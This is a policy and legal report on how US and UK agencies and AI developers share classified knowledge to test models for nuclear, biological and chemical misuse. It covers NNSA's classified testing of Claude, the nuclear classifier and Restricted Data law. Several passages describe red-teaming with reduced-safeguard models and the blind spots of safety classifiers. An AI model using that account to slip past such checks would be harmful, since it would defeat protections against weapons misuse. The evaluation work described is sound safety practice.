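# Sharing classified knowledge between governments and AI developers to prevent weapons misuse

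## What AI developers do not know about weapons, and what governments do not see of AI use

Companies that build large AI models try to stop those models from helping people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or attack computer systems. To do this well, they need to know which information is dangerous, but governments keep some of that knowledge secret. Since 2024, companies and government agencies have set up several arrangements to work around this, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Officials have tested AI models inside secret government computer systems, a company has built a filter from a government list, and developers have agreed to let officials test models before release. In each case, only some information passes between the company and the security agency.

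Suppose a tester at an AI company asks an unreleased model about the physics of a nuclear weapon and gets a detailed, confident answer. The tester does not know whether it is correct, because the people who could check it work with classified information. Even if it is correct, it may be in a university textbook, in which case the model has added little, or it may be obscure but concern a step that has never been an obstacle to building a weapon. An official with the right background might be able to assess the answer quickly, but confirming it to an outsider would disclose classified information.

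OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described this problem in February 2025 in the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI had given the model two nuclear tests. One had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, and the other had harder questions that called for expert or hands-on knowledge. OpenAI concluded that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but added that this judgement was "limited by what we can test". It had used no classified information, so it could not properly assess certain steps in weapons development. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the involvement of the US Department of Energy. OpenAI has since replaced that model, but the same limit applies to newer ones, because building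 a better model does not give a company the classified information it would need to check the model's answers.

A model that only rearranges public facts could still produce sensitive information, so checking whether an answer is already public helps less than one might expect. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. On one reading of US law, nuclear design information is secret from the moment it exists, whatever its sources.

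Testers want to measure uplift, which is the help a person gets from an AI model towards making or using a weapon, beyond what they could do without it. This requires a baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses what a person could find in internet archives, scientific literature or technical manuals, and recommends human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) that it measures success against what a person could achieve with the tools available in 2023. With either baseline, someone has to assess the participants' work, and for nuclear weapons that person would need to know the secret answers.

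### What a safeguard needs

To build a safeguard, a developer needs a list of what counts as dangerous, a set of test questions with known answers, and someone who can judge the model's answers. This person matters most for long answers, which can be right in outline but wrong in one critical detail.

Developers use all of this in red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a system do what it should not. If the model refuses every request, testers learn something about its safeguards but very little about the model's underlying knowledge. They therefore often work with a reduced-safeguard model, a version from which the developer has removed some or all of the refusals and filters. Anthropic calls its version "helpful-only" and used one for the red-teaming and uplift trials of Opus 4.6.

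Once the public is using a model, the company also relies on classifiers, which are AI systems that label conversations as concerning or benign so that the company can block or review the concerning ones. In a 2025 account, Anthropic compared its classifier for nuclear topics to an email spam filter. A classifier's detection rate is the share of truly concerning conversations that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly concerning.

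A classifier can have a high detection rate and a low false positive rate but still have poor precision when what it looks for is rare, as Anthropic says nuclear conversations are. In a hypothetical case, a company handles a million conversations, of which ten are concerning, and its classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags nine of the ten, along with about a thousand harmless conversations. Precision is therefore below 1%, and reviewers must read more than a hundred harmless conversations for each concerning one.

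The company and the government each have only part of the information needed to calculate these numbers. To measure the detection rate, someone has to judge which conversations are truly concerning, which for nuclear weapons requires classified knowledge. To measure the false positive rate in real use, someone has to look at what ordinary people ask, and the company has those records. Measuring precision in real use requires both, because someone who knows what is dangerous has to review the actual flagged conversations.

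### How far a company can get alone

AI developers need classified knowledge much more for testing some weapons risks than others, and they need it least for cyber. OpenAI tested its deep research system on capture-the-flag challenges at high school, college and professional level. In these contests, a competitor breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. A developer can score the results without a government official because the text is either found or not. Governments do hold secrets that help in judging how much a score matters, such as unpublished software flaws and intelligence on what hostile hackers can already do.

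A company with money can hire much of the expertise it needs in biology. OpenAI ran six tests on chemical and biological threats, including laboratory protocols, virology troubleshooting and the practical know-how that experts rarely write down. It concluded that deep research could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, and that its models were close to being able to help novices meaningfully. A year later Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with multiple-choice and open-ended questions, long tasks using software tools, red-teaming by biodefence experts, and uplift trials. In one trial, on creative biology, people with the model performed about twice as well as people without it, though the expert judges did not broadly rate any single plan as highly creative or likely to succeed.

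A private firm produced that result, using a comparison group and qualified judges, and it is much more informative than anything OpenAI could offer on nuclear weapons. It is still hard to interpret. Anthropic said it was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and how uplift in a test carries over to the real world. Governments may know more about both from their past weapons programmes and from intelligence on who is trying to make which weapons.

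The record of company testing for chemical weapons is thin, more because of priorities than secrecy. OpenAI described none of its six tests as a chemistry test. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it ran no specific chemical evaluations of its own because it put biological risks first; it monitored for chemical misuse and relied on partners for the assessment. By May, however, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 listed both chemical and biological weapons among the areas the company had evaluated under its safety policy.

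The summary of that May document does not list nuclear weapons among the evaluated areas. Anthropic said in February that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations internally and left them to its government partner. A company can write questions on the unclassified part of the subject, as OpenAI did, and hire physicists to mark the answers, but it cannot write a complete list of dangers, because the list would contain secrets. It also cannot provide anyone to judge answers that involve classified information.

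Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, doubts that AI models have many nuclear secrets to protect. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier to catch nuclear secrets is moot if Claude never had access to them. The Phillips case weakens her argument somewhat, because he had no access to secrets either, though a student's paper design is a long way from a working weapon. OpenAI has noted that the physical steps are also a barrier, because states tightly control nuclear material and the plants that process it are expensive and hard to hide. Testers with access to the secrets can find out how far a model can get on information alone, but Anthropic does not publish what its government partner has found, so outsiders cannot tell whether Khlaaf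 is right.

### What agencies cannot see

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, knows more about nuclear weapons than any other US agency. It maintains the country's stockpile and works against proliferation. The Commerce Department runs a general AI testing centre, which opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in 2026. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) quotes an unnamed senior official who called the centre the "primary port of call for U.S. AI developers". Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

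These bodies can draw on experts who know what a dangerous answer looks like, but they do not see people's conversations with AI models. They can examine a model's internals, or an unreleased model, only if the developer lets them. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, said in November 2024 in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* that industry leads in building frontier models, while the federal government has the expertise to evaluate them for certain national security risks.

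An agency that has only the public version of a product can measure how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests, but may badly underestimate what the model could do if someone bypassed those refusals. An agency that has never seen users' conversations will also guess wrongly about what harmless interest in nuclear weapons looks like. Even Anthropic, which does see these conversations, found them "more complex and surprising" than the ones it had invented for testing.

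The Institute for Security and Technology's *Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator*, a training programme for mid-career officials and analysts, is based on the observation that policy debates are moving faster than practitioners are gaining direct experience of how AI systems are built, tested and deployed. After a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with the first group of participants, Catherine Murphy, who works on nuclear policy at the institute, called for shared literacy between AI developers and nuclear policymakers (Murphy, in *Two Black Boxes*). The programme is mainly about AI inside nuclear weapons systems, which is a separate subject, but people who have never watched a developer test a model will also struggle to say what a useful list of dangers should contain.

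AI developers have reasons not to give agencies all the information they lack. Users tell AI models about their health, work and legal troubles, and a company that passed such conversations to a nuclear weapons agency would lose their trust and might break its own promises to them. When Anthropic and the NNSA needed conversations to test their classifier, they used more than 300 invented ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, this was to protect privacy. Developers also have commercial reasons, which are just as strong. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, are among a developer's most valuable property, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. A competitor who saw an unreleased model would also learn what the developer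 was about to release. Because governments buy AI from several rival firms, each firm has some reason to be careful about what it shares with them.

### What can cross the boundary

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. A security clearance is an official finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to a given level. The holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the particular information, so a weapons physicist with the highest clearance cannot browse intelligence files on pathogens. A classified environment is a computer system approved to hold information at a stated level, and only cleared people can use it.

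These rules allow a developer to place a copy of its model in a classified environment, ideally with reduced safeguards. Cleared officials can then ask it questions that would reveal secrets if typed into the company's ordinary service, and compare its answers with what they know to be true. Anthropic told Axios that it believed its work with the NNSA in 2024 was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company has to hand over a copy of a valuable product, and it learns nothing about the danger until the government shares some of its findings.

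Governments can give developers a list or rule drawn from classified knowledge. The NNSA wrote a set of nuclear risk indicators at a level of secrecy that allowed it to share them, and Anthropic's staff turned them into a classifier. The company can apply such a list to every conversation without an official present. But a reader can also learn from the list what is worth knowing, so the officials who write it have reason to keep it general, and the company cannot tell what they left out. Copies also spread beyond the first recipient. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

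A verdict, which may be a score, a pass or a fail, or general advice, reveals less than a list. The NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance" from its nuclear evaluations. A company can learn from a verdict that it has a problem, but not easily how to fix it. An engineer who knows that a model did badly, but not on which questions, has to guess what to change and then wait for another round of testing. The company also has to take the verdict on trust, and the public usually does not see it.

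The last option is to have cleared staff on both sides. Company employees with clearances and a need to know can read the evidence behind a verdict and challenge it, and officials who spend time with the developer's engineers can learn how the model works and what its users ask. This allows the fullest conversation of the four exchanges but reaches the fewest people. A cleared employee can tell colleagues without clearances that a safeguard needs changing, but often cannot explain why.

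## Why nuclear design knowledge is secret by law, even for a company testing its own model

Most information becomes secret in the United States only when an official decides it should be. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it replaced with a new version in 1954. The Act created a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, a short definition taken from the Act, lists the subjects covered: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. All information on these subjects is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category.

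*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) explains that Restricted Data is unusual because it is classified automatically. Under the ordinary system, based on presidential orders, information becomes classified when an authorised official determines that it meets the criteria. The Act instead applies to any information that fits the definition of Restricted Data from the moment someone produces it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". This is true even if the government does not own or control the information, so a physicist working at home or an AI company can produce Restricted Data.

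The first draft of the 1946 law would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only related technical information. But a witness told senators that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and the final version covered nearly everything about atomic energy. Congress had also learned of Soviet spying and doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough.

The Department of Energy still decides whether a particular document fits the definition. Under regulations from 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify information that a private party had generated, and only personally and in writing. The Secretary first used this power in June 2001, for a process that separates isotopes with lasers. The rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that information is secret from birth. A company could argue that its own work is not Restricted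 Data until the Secretary classifies it in writing, and the government could reply that the Act's definition applies anyway.

### What the Act forbids

The criminal provisions are in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. They differ mainly in the state of mind that prosecutors have to prove.

| Section | Act | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the US or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
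| 2274(b) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Reason to believe that the data will be used in either of these ways | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the US or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| 2276 | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying certain documents | Intent to injure the US or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $20,000 fine |
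| 2277 | Passing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, by current or former government staff, contractors or licensees | Knowingly, with at least reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

A person who merely creates Restricted Data commits none of these offences. An employee who reads a model's answer in good faith doesn't either, because acquiring the data is a crime only with hostile intent. Passing it on is riskier, because "reason to believe" that it will benefit a foreign nation is enough, even if that nation is not an enemy.

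Section 2277 of the U.S. Code is stricter for people who have worked for the government, because it does not require any expectation of harm. On a plain reading, it covers not only retired weapons scientists but also contractors of any federal agency and their employees, which would include an AI company that sells its model to the government.

Under the U.S. Code, only the Attorney General can bring a case over Restricted Data. Such prosecutions are very rare, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by two researchers who favour restrictions on dangerous AI. One reason is that a trial may expose more secrets. In 2008 prosecutors brought espionage charges against a man accused of acting as an agent for Israel, although the roughly 150 documents he had shared included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons.

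The government can also act before anyone discloses anything. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* (2016), the Attorney General may ask a court to stop a person who "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation.

Under the U.S. Code, the Department of Energy must keep Restricted Data under continuous review and declassify what it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Together with the Defense Department, it can also take information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons out of the Restricted Data category. Officials call this information Formerly Restricted Data, but it is still classified, according to the Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data*. In 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu told Congress that some of it contained sensitive design information that needed stricter protection, according to Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy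 Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*. Congress changed the law in 2013 so that the two departments could return such information to the Restricted Data category.

### United States v. Progressive

The government has gone to court only once to stop a private party from publishing Restricted Data. In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and combined what they told him with other information he had gathered openly.

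The court's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) recounts the events. On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On 1 March the department's general counsel told the editors by telephone that publication would injure the United States and help other nations. The next day an official offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine refused on 7 March, the government sued on 8 March, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March.

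The magazine's lawyers argued that the information was already public and that other countries either had it or could get it. According to affidavits reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, experts on its side believed that competent scientists could reach the same ideas from public documents and reasoning. According to one affidavit, the basic secret was in eleven lines of the manuscript.

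The government accepted that some of the information was public but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, supported the government and swore that the public literature did not contain the design ideas in the article. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, had asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of Bethe's own article on the hydrogen bomb. Quist records that the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

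Warren suggested that the two sides try mediation. A last-minute plea for voluntary restraint failed, as *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* reported at the time, and on 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the situation until a court can decide the full case. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, remarking that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but he thought it might let a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and get a weapon sooner.

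Warren also had to address a 1971 Supreme Court decision that allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US policy in Vietnam. He said that those papers dealt with past events, that the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and that no specific statute had covered them. He thought that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage free speech, but that the greater risk was wrongly allowing it, which "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

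The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. It ended because others, including the newspaper *Press Connection*, published essentially the same information and the government dropped the lawsuit. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

No appeals court has ever decided whether the government can constitutionally make privately produced information secret from the moment it is created. The only ruling is a preliminary one by a trial judge, who relied on written affidavits, and other courts do not have to follow it. The question has not returned to court partly because private parties usually comply when officials ask. In the 1960s, for example, four companies researching gas centrifuges for uranium enrichment stopped at the government's request.

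Under the born-secret reading of the law, the bomb design that John Aristotle Phillips produced as a student in 1976 was Restricted Data from the moment he wrote it. He wanted to persuade the government to guard plutonium better, and reasoned that if he could design a bomb, "almost any intelligent person could".

Warren would probably have disagreed with that last step. He credited Morland with knowing which facts mattered and asking the right questions, and thought it relevant that most people could not have done the same with those sources. This part of his reasoning is the most awkward for AI developers, because a capable model might supply the expertise he thought most readers lacked.

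### Outputs, weights and the developer's own warnings

The Act does not mention AI. In their Princeton CITP article, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argue by analogy from the *Progressive* case that a model that gives a user instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it put the answer together from public sources. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer for information about its model's outputs.

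They consider the chance of liability high in such a case, which seems too confident for criminal law. A prosecutor would have to identify a person or company that communicated the data and prove its state of mind, and a developer may not know what its model told a particular user. The government could get an injunction more easily. It would still need to show that a violation had occurred or was imminent, but Warren did not demand much evidence about what the publishers believed.

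Model weights are harder to fit into the Act. Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. They suggest that if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from published weights, the weights, or at least those that hold the information, might be born secret from the moment training put it there. The developer of a closed model may be able to filter the secrets out of the model's answers, in which case perhaps only unfiltered outputs would be born secret.

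The wording of the Act does not clearly support this distinction. Congress defined Restricted Data by its subject, so a document containing it is still Restricted Data when locked in a safe. By the same logic, a closed model that contained nuclear secrets would contain Restricted Data, and a filter would only stop the company from communicating it. The criminal provisions apply to information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, a phrase that could cover model weights. But nobody could easily separate the secret weights from the rest, because researchers understand little of how models work internally. In practice, a company can repair a faulty filter but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

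Zhang and Henderson also suggest that a developer's own warnings could count against it. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that models had come substantially closer to posing real risks in several areas, including nuclear weapons. Warren treated the publishers' "reason to believe" as largely settled once he had found the article dangerous. A court that followed his reasoning might find that a developer that had publicly warned about nuclear risks had reason to believe its model's outputs could injure the United States.

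This comparison has a weakness because the warnings to *The Progressive* were far more specific. A week before the lawsuit, officials had twice told the magazine that this particular article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries. A general warning about future models does not identify which answers contain secrets. If courts accepted the argument, developers would also have a legal reason to test less and publish fewer warnings.

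If the Act covers AI outputs, it may limit what individual states can do. Zhang and Henderson discuss SB-1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for some mass-casualty harms, including those from nuclear weapons. They argue that the Act may override such rules, at least for nuclear information, because Congress did not include a clause preserving state powers. They want the federal government to publish clear thresholds and guidance, since informal conversations with officials may work for a few large developers but not for smaller ones.

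When Quist was writing, the Energy Department let researchers work openly on most new methods of isotope separation until a method showed a "reasonable potential" to produce practical quantities of nuclear material. Officials could use this as a partial precedent for setting a threshold for AI models, though they would have to decide what to measure.

### Constitutional objections

The main objection is that the First Amendment protects speech from prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it takes place. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. The government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and citing national security is not enough. Restricted Data is such a broad category that it includes a great deal of information whose publication would not cause damage of this kind. Morland later objected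 that the doctrine restricts debate about the one policy that has put the nation's survival at risk, because the category covers how countries use nuclear weapons as well as how they make them.

Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to AI models. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's answers as an extension of the user's speech, and training algorithms as ideas that engineers discuss. They expect less protection for weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case on encryption software, in which an appeals court distinguished code that people can read from code written only for computers. If they are right, the government could restrict the release of weights more easily than it could stop a magazine article containing the same information.

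The government could also cite cases in which it won. In 2010 the Supreme Court let it forbid a group from training designated terrorist organisations, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. An engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions argued that code is speech, but in 2008 a trial court refused to dismiss the charges. Neither case involved privately produced Restricted Data. The government's case would be strongest if it could identify a specific design fact in a model and show which countries lacked that fact, as it tried to do in 1979.

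### How the law affects a company's own nuclear test

Suppose an AI company asks a physicist who has never held a clearance to write test questions on nuclear weapon design, with an answer key. She can lawfully do this, since the Atomic Energy Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data. If she uses only declassified facts, the key will contain no Restricted Data, but the test will mostly measure whether the model has learned public information. To find out whether the model can go further, she needs questions with unpublished answers, and if she works one out correctly, she may have created Restricted Data.

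She cannot easily find out whether her answer key contains Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *RD FRD Subject Area Indicators* (2018) publicly lists subjects that may signal Restricted Data, but not which facts are secret. If the department examined her key and found Restricted Data in it, she might lose the right to keep it because she has no clearance.

Emailing the answer key to a colleague is a communication. It would be hard to convict her, because neither she nor the company expects anyone to harm the United States with it. Publishing the questions and answers for other developers to use would be much riskier, because the company would be telling the world which answers were correct. The government could ask for an injunction, as it did in 1979.

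The company then hires a retired weapons scientist to mark the model's answers. He is in a worse position than the physicist, because section 2277 applies to him for life. If he marks an unpublished answer as right when he knows it is, he confirms it to the company, even if his motive is good. The fine of up to $12,500 is small, but the U.S. Code also lets the government use other laws against him. Managers who arranged to receive the information could be guilty of conspiracy.

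People with clearances are required to neither confirm nor deny classified information that appears in public. If they corrected only the false claims, readers could work out that the rest were true. Telling someone that a result is wrong can also help them. In 1940 US scientists withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made the same measurements but got them wrong, and they spent the rest of the war trying to use heavy water, which they never had enough of. A suggestion to measure again might have changed the course of their programme.

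The lawsuit against *The Progressive* shows how the government's response to a claim can help confirm it. The magazine had asked officials whether Morland's article was accurate. The officials went to court to keep the article secret, and the district court then stated in a public opinion that it described the bomb more accurately than anything in the open literature.

Storing the results is a problem even if the answer key was harmless. If the model produces a correct, unpublished design detail, the company's logs contain Restricted Data, which only people with clearances may access. Engineers, and often an outside cloud provider, can read ordinary logs. The company could delete the logs, and if it did so in good faith, it would not commit the crime of destroying documents, which requires hostile intent. But the company would lose the evidence that its model was dangerous, and might never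 know that it had.

### Legal routes to access

A company can avoid most of these problems if cleared people do the work in an approved place. Employees need a clearance that covers Restricted Data, such as the Energy Department's Q clearance, and a need to know the information. The company's premises and computers also need approval to hold it. All this takes time and money, so it is simpler for officials to run the test on government computers, which is how the nuclear agency NNSA has tested AI models.

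The Energy Department can grant access permits to private companies that want to use Restricted Data, and the four centrifuge companies had such permits. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, the permits do not cover Top Secret information or anything on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. A company could therefore get a permit for some information on civilian nuclear energy, but not for the information it would need to grade a test of its model's weapons knowledge.

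The government could also declassify the answers. It has released a great deal of nuclear information since 1946, some of it to support civilian nuclear power and arms control. But it cannot declassify a fact for one company and keep it secret from everyone else. A general list of warning signs, like the one NNSA shared with Anthropic, reveals less than the answers would.

Foreign staff and testing bodies face a further barrier. US law forbids exchanging Restricted Data with other countries except under specific agreements, and the government can share weapon design information only in narrow circumstances. One exception is for countries that have already made substantial progress on their own nuclear weapons, as Britain has. But an agreement between governments does not give a company's British employees access to this information.

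### Chemical and biological knowledge

No equivalent of Restricted Data exists for chemical or biological weapons. Scientists publish most of the relevant knowledge because they also need it for medicine, agriculture and industry. Governments classify some of it, such as their own defence research and their intelligence on other countries' programmes, but they do so through the ordinary system, in which an official must decide to classify the information. If a company's biologist works out something dangerous about a pathogen from published papers, her discovery is not automatically classified. She can write it into an answer key and discuss it with colleagues without breaking secrecy law, though export controls and other laws may still limit what she shares. A former government scientist can also mark the model's answers, provided he reveals nothing classified from his old job.

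In these fields, dangerous information stays out of print mainly because scientists and editors choose not to publish it. The American Society for Microbiology began screening papers for its journals in 2002 for information that people could misuse. Nuclear physicists relied on similar restraint before the government took control. In 1940 the Princeton physicist L. A. Turner withheld a paper on making plutonium in a reactor, but a journal soon published a report from Berkeley that hinted at the same idea. Quist recounts that British scientists were annoyed enough to protest through their embassy.

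In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists told Judge Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce "means of destruction that ought not be published", and recommended settling such disputes outside court. AI developers and governments now have much more freedom to settle these questions between themselves in biology and chemistry than in nuclear weapons. An official can tell an engineer without a security clearance which published biological or chemical methods worry him and why, as long as the official does not draw on classified work.

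## Government nuclear tests of AI models inside classified computer systems

In April 2024, NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on a computer system approved for Top Secret information. Anthropic had released the model the month before. The company could not easily obtain the secrets it needed to grade the model's answers about nuclear weapons itself, so it supplied the model to officials who already knew them. NNSA also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from June 2024, and Axios reported that November that the pilot would run through February 2025. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

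Anthropic gives two starting dates. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) dates the formal partnership to February 2024, so the two sides may have signed an agreement two months before testing began.

NNSA's own staff red-teamed Claude by questioning it and judging its answers against what they knew. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) explains that the government did this work directly because information about nuclear weapons is uniquely sensitive. Anthropic told NNSA how it finds and reduces risks from other kinds of weapons, and the agency adapted those methods to nuclear weapons. In return, NNSA gave the company general feedback without the evidence behind it.

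Anthropic has revealed little about the method. Its 2025 accounts of the partnership don't give the number of testers, questions or hours. They also don't specify whether NNSA had a model with reduced safeguards or the public version, which matters a great deal for interpreting any result. Axios described the aim as checking that Claude was not sharing dangerous information, which fits a test of the public version. Anthropic later wrote that NNSA was evaluating Claude for "knowledge relevant to nuclear and radiological risk", which would be hard to do with a model that kept refusing.

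The pilot was also too slow to be used for deciding whether to release a model. Claude 3 Sonnet was already public when NNSA started testing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been public for eight months when the pilot was due to end. By March 2025, Anthropic had replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### A Top Secret system may not be approved for Restricted Data

Classified information in the United States has both a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and a category. Intelligence reports and most other secrets belong to the ordinary category, but a document on nuclear weapon design might be Secret/Restricted Data.

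A computer system needs approval for both the level and the category of the classified information it holds. One that holds Top Secret intelligence may lack approval for Restricted Data, even at the lower Secret level, and a system approved for Secret/Restricted Data cannot hold any Top Secret material.

Axios called the environment for the Claude tests top secret, and Anthropic has called it classified or secure, but neither mentioned Restricted Data. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud system with "enterprise authorization" to process Secret/Restricted Data. A smaller system could have had its own approval in 2024, however, so the first tests could still have involved such data.

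If the tests excluded Restricted Data, a weapons scientist could still ask Claude an open question and compare the answer with what she remembered. But she could not enter a secret design detail to see whether Claude would correct it or build on it, or load an answer key for automated grading. Even Claude's answer to the open question could be Restricted Data if it were correct and unpublished. A system for testing nuclear knowledge therefore needs approval for Restricted Data even if the testers never enter any.

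### What President Biden ordered in October 2024

Six months after NNSA started testing Claude, the White House made such tests a standing duty. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the lead on voluntary unclassified tests of frontier models. He excluded nuclear risk from its work and gave that to the Department of Energy, which was to act mainly through NNSA. He set three deadlines:

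- **21 February 2025 (120 days):** The department was to "seek to develop" the ability to test models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks.
- **22 April 2025 (180 days):** It was to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at an appropriate classification level.
- **21 July 2025 (270 days), and at least once a year after that:** It was to send the president an assessment through his national security adviser.

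The first deadline was less strict than it looks because the order said only to "seek to" develop the ability. Biden gave the National Security Agency the same 120 days for classified cyber tests, but required it to develop the ability to run them.

The nuclear facilities had to run both classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data and "relevant classified threat information". Testers could learn from the threat information which countries or groups are looking for a particular piece of weapons knowledge. Because such intelligence can be Top Secret, NNSA might need a system with several approvals, or more than one system.

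Biden also asked for automated evaluations, which NNSA was to update regularly. A computer puts a fixed set of questions to a model and marks the replies, so officials can test a new model without repeating months of manual questioning. If the questions cover real secrets, the answer key is Restricted Data, and neither the developer nor the public can check whether the test is sound. The department was also to build an interface through which human experts could question a model about risks that a fixed list would miss.

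The department also had to prepare the technical and legal means to move models into these facilities quickly. NNSA can download the weights of an open-weight model, but it needs the developer's agreement to get a proprietary one, because Biden placed duties on agencies and kept the testing voluntary for companies. The 30-day limit started only when NNSA had the model, so the department would not miss a deadline if a developer supplied the model late or never.

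NNSA was to test each model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Tests of the unmodified model show what an ordinary user might get from it, and fine-tuning can show what a thief or a hostile government might get from the same weights with some extra work.

The yearly assessment consisted of a summary of the findings, a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting, and a statement on whether the test methods were adequate. The recommendation had to cover any steps needed to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The White House was therefore already planning for the possibility of a commercial model revealing such data.

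Agencies had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it was to tell the developer mainly through the institute. A warning from NNSA would therefore normally reach a company through a body that did not lead nuclear testing. Anthropic, which already had a partnership with NNSA, was better placed to receive such a warning than a developer that dealt only with the institute.

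Biden also told the department to set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests by July 2025.

### Whether the order still stands

All of these deadlines fell after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day, he revoked the 2023 executive order under which Biden had issued the memorandum. The revocation did not by itself cancel the memorandum, but it is unclear whether the government still treats it as binding. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policies, lists the memorandum as enacted, which confirms that a president issued it but is only weak evidence that agencies must still follow it.

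NNSA carried out some of the work. In March 2025, a month after the first deadline, Anthropic wrote that the agency was evaluating Claude in a classified environment. In its account of the nuclear classifier later that year, Anthropic said the evaluations were continuing, and in November it described the partnership as current. But NNSA had started before Biden gave the order, so it may have just been continuing an existing project. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed that the automated evaluations exist, that NNSA met the 30-day limit or that the president received an assessment. Biden did not require the department to publish any of this.

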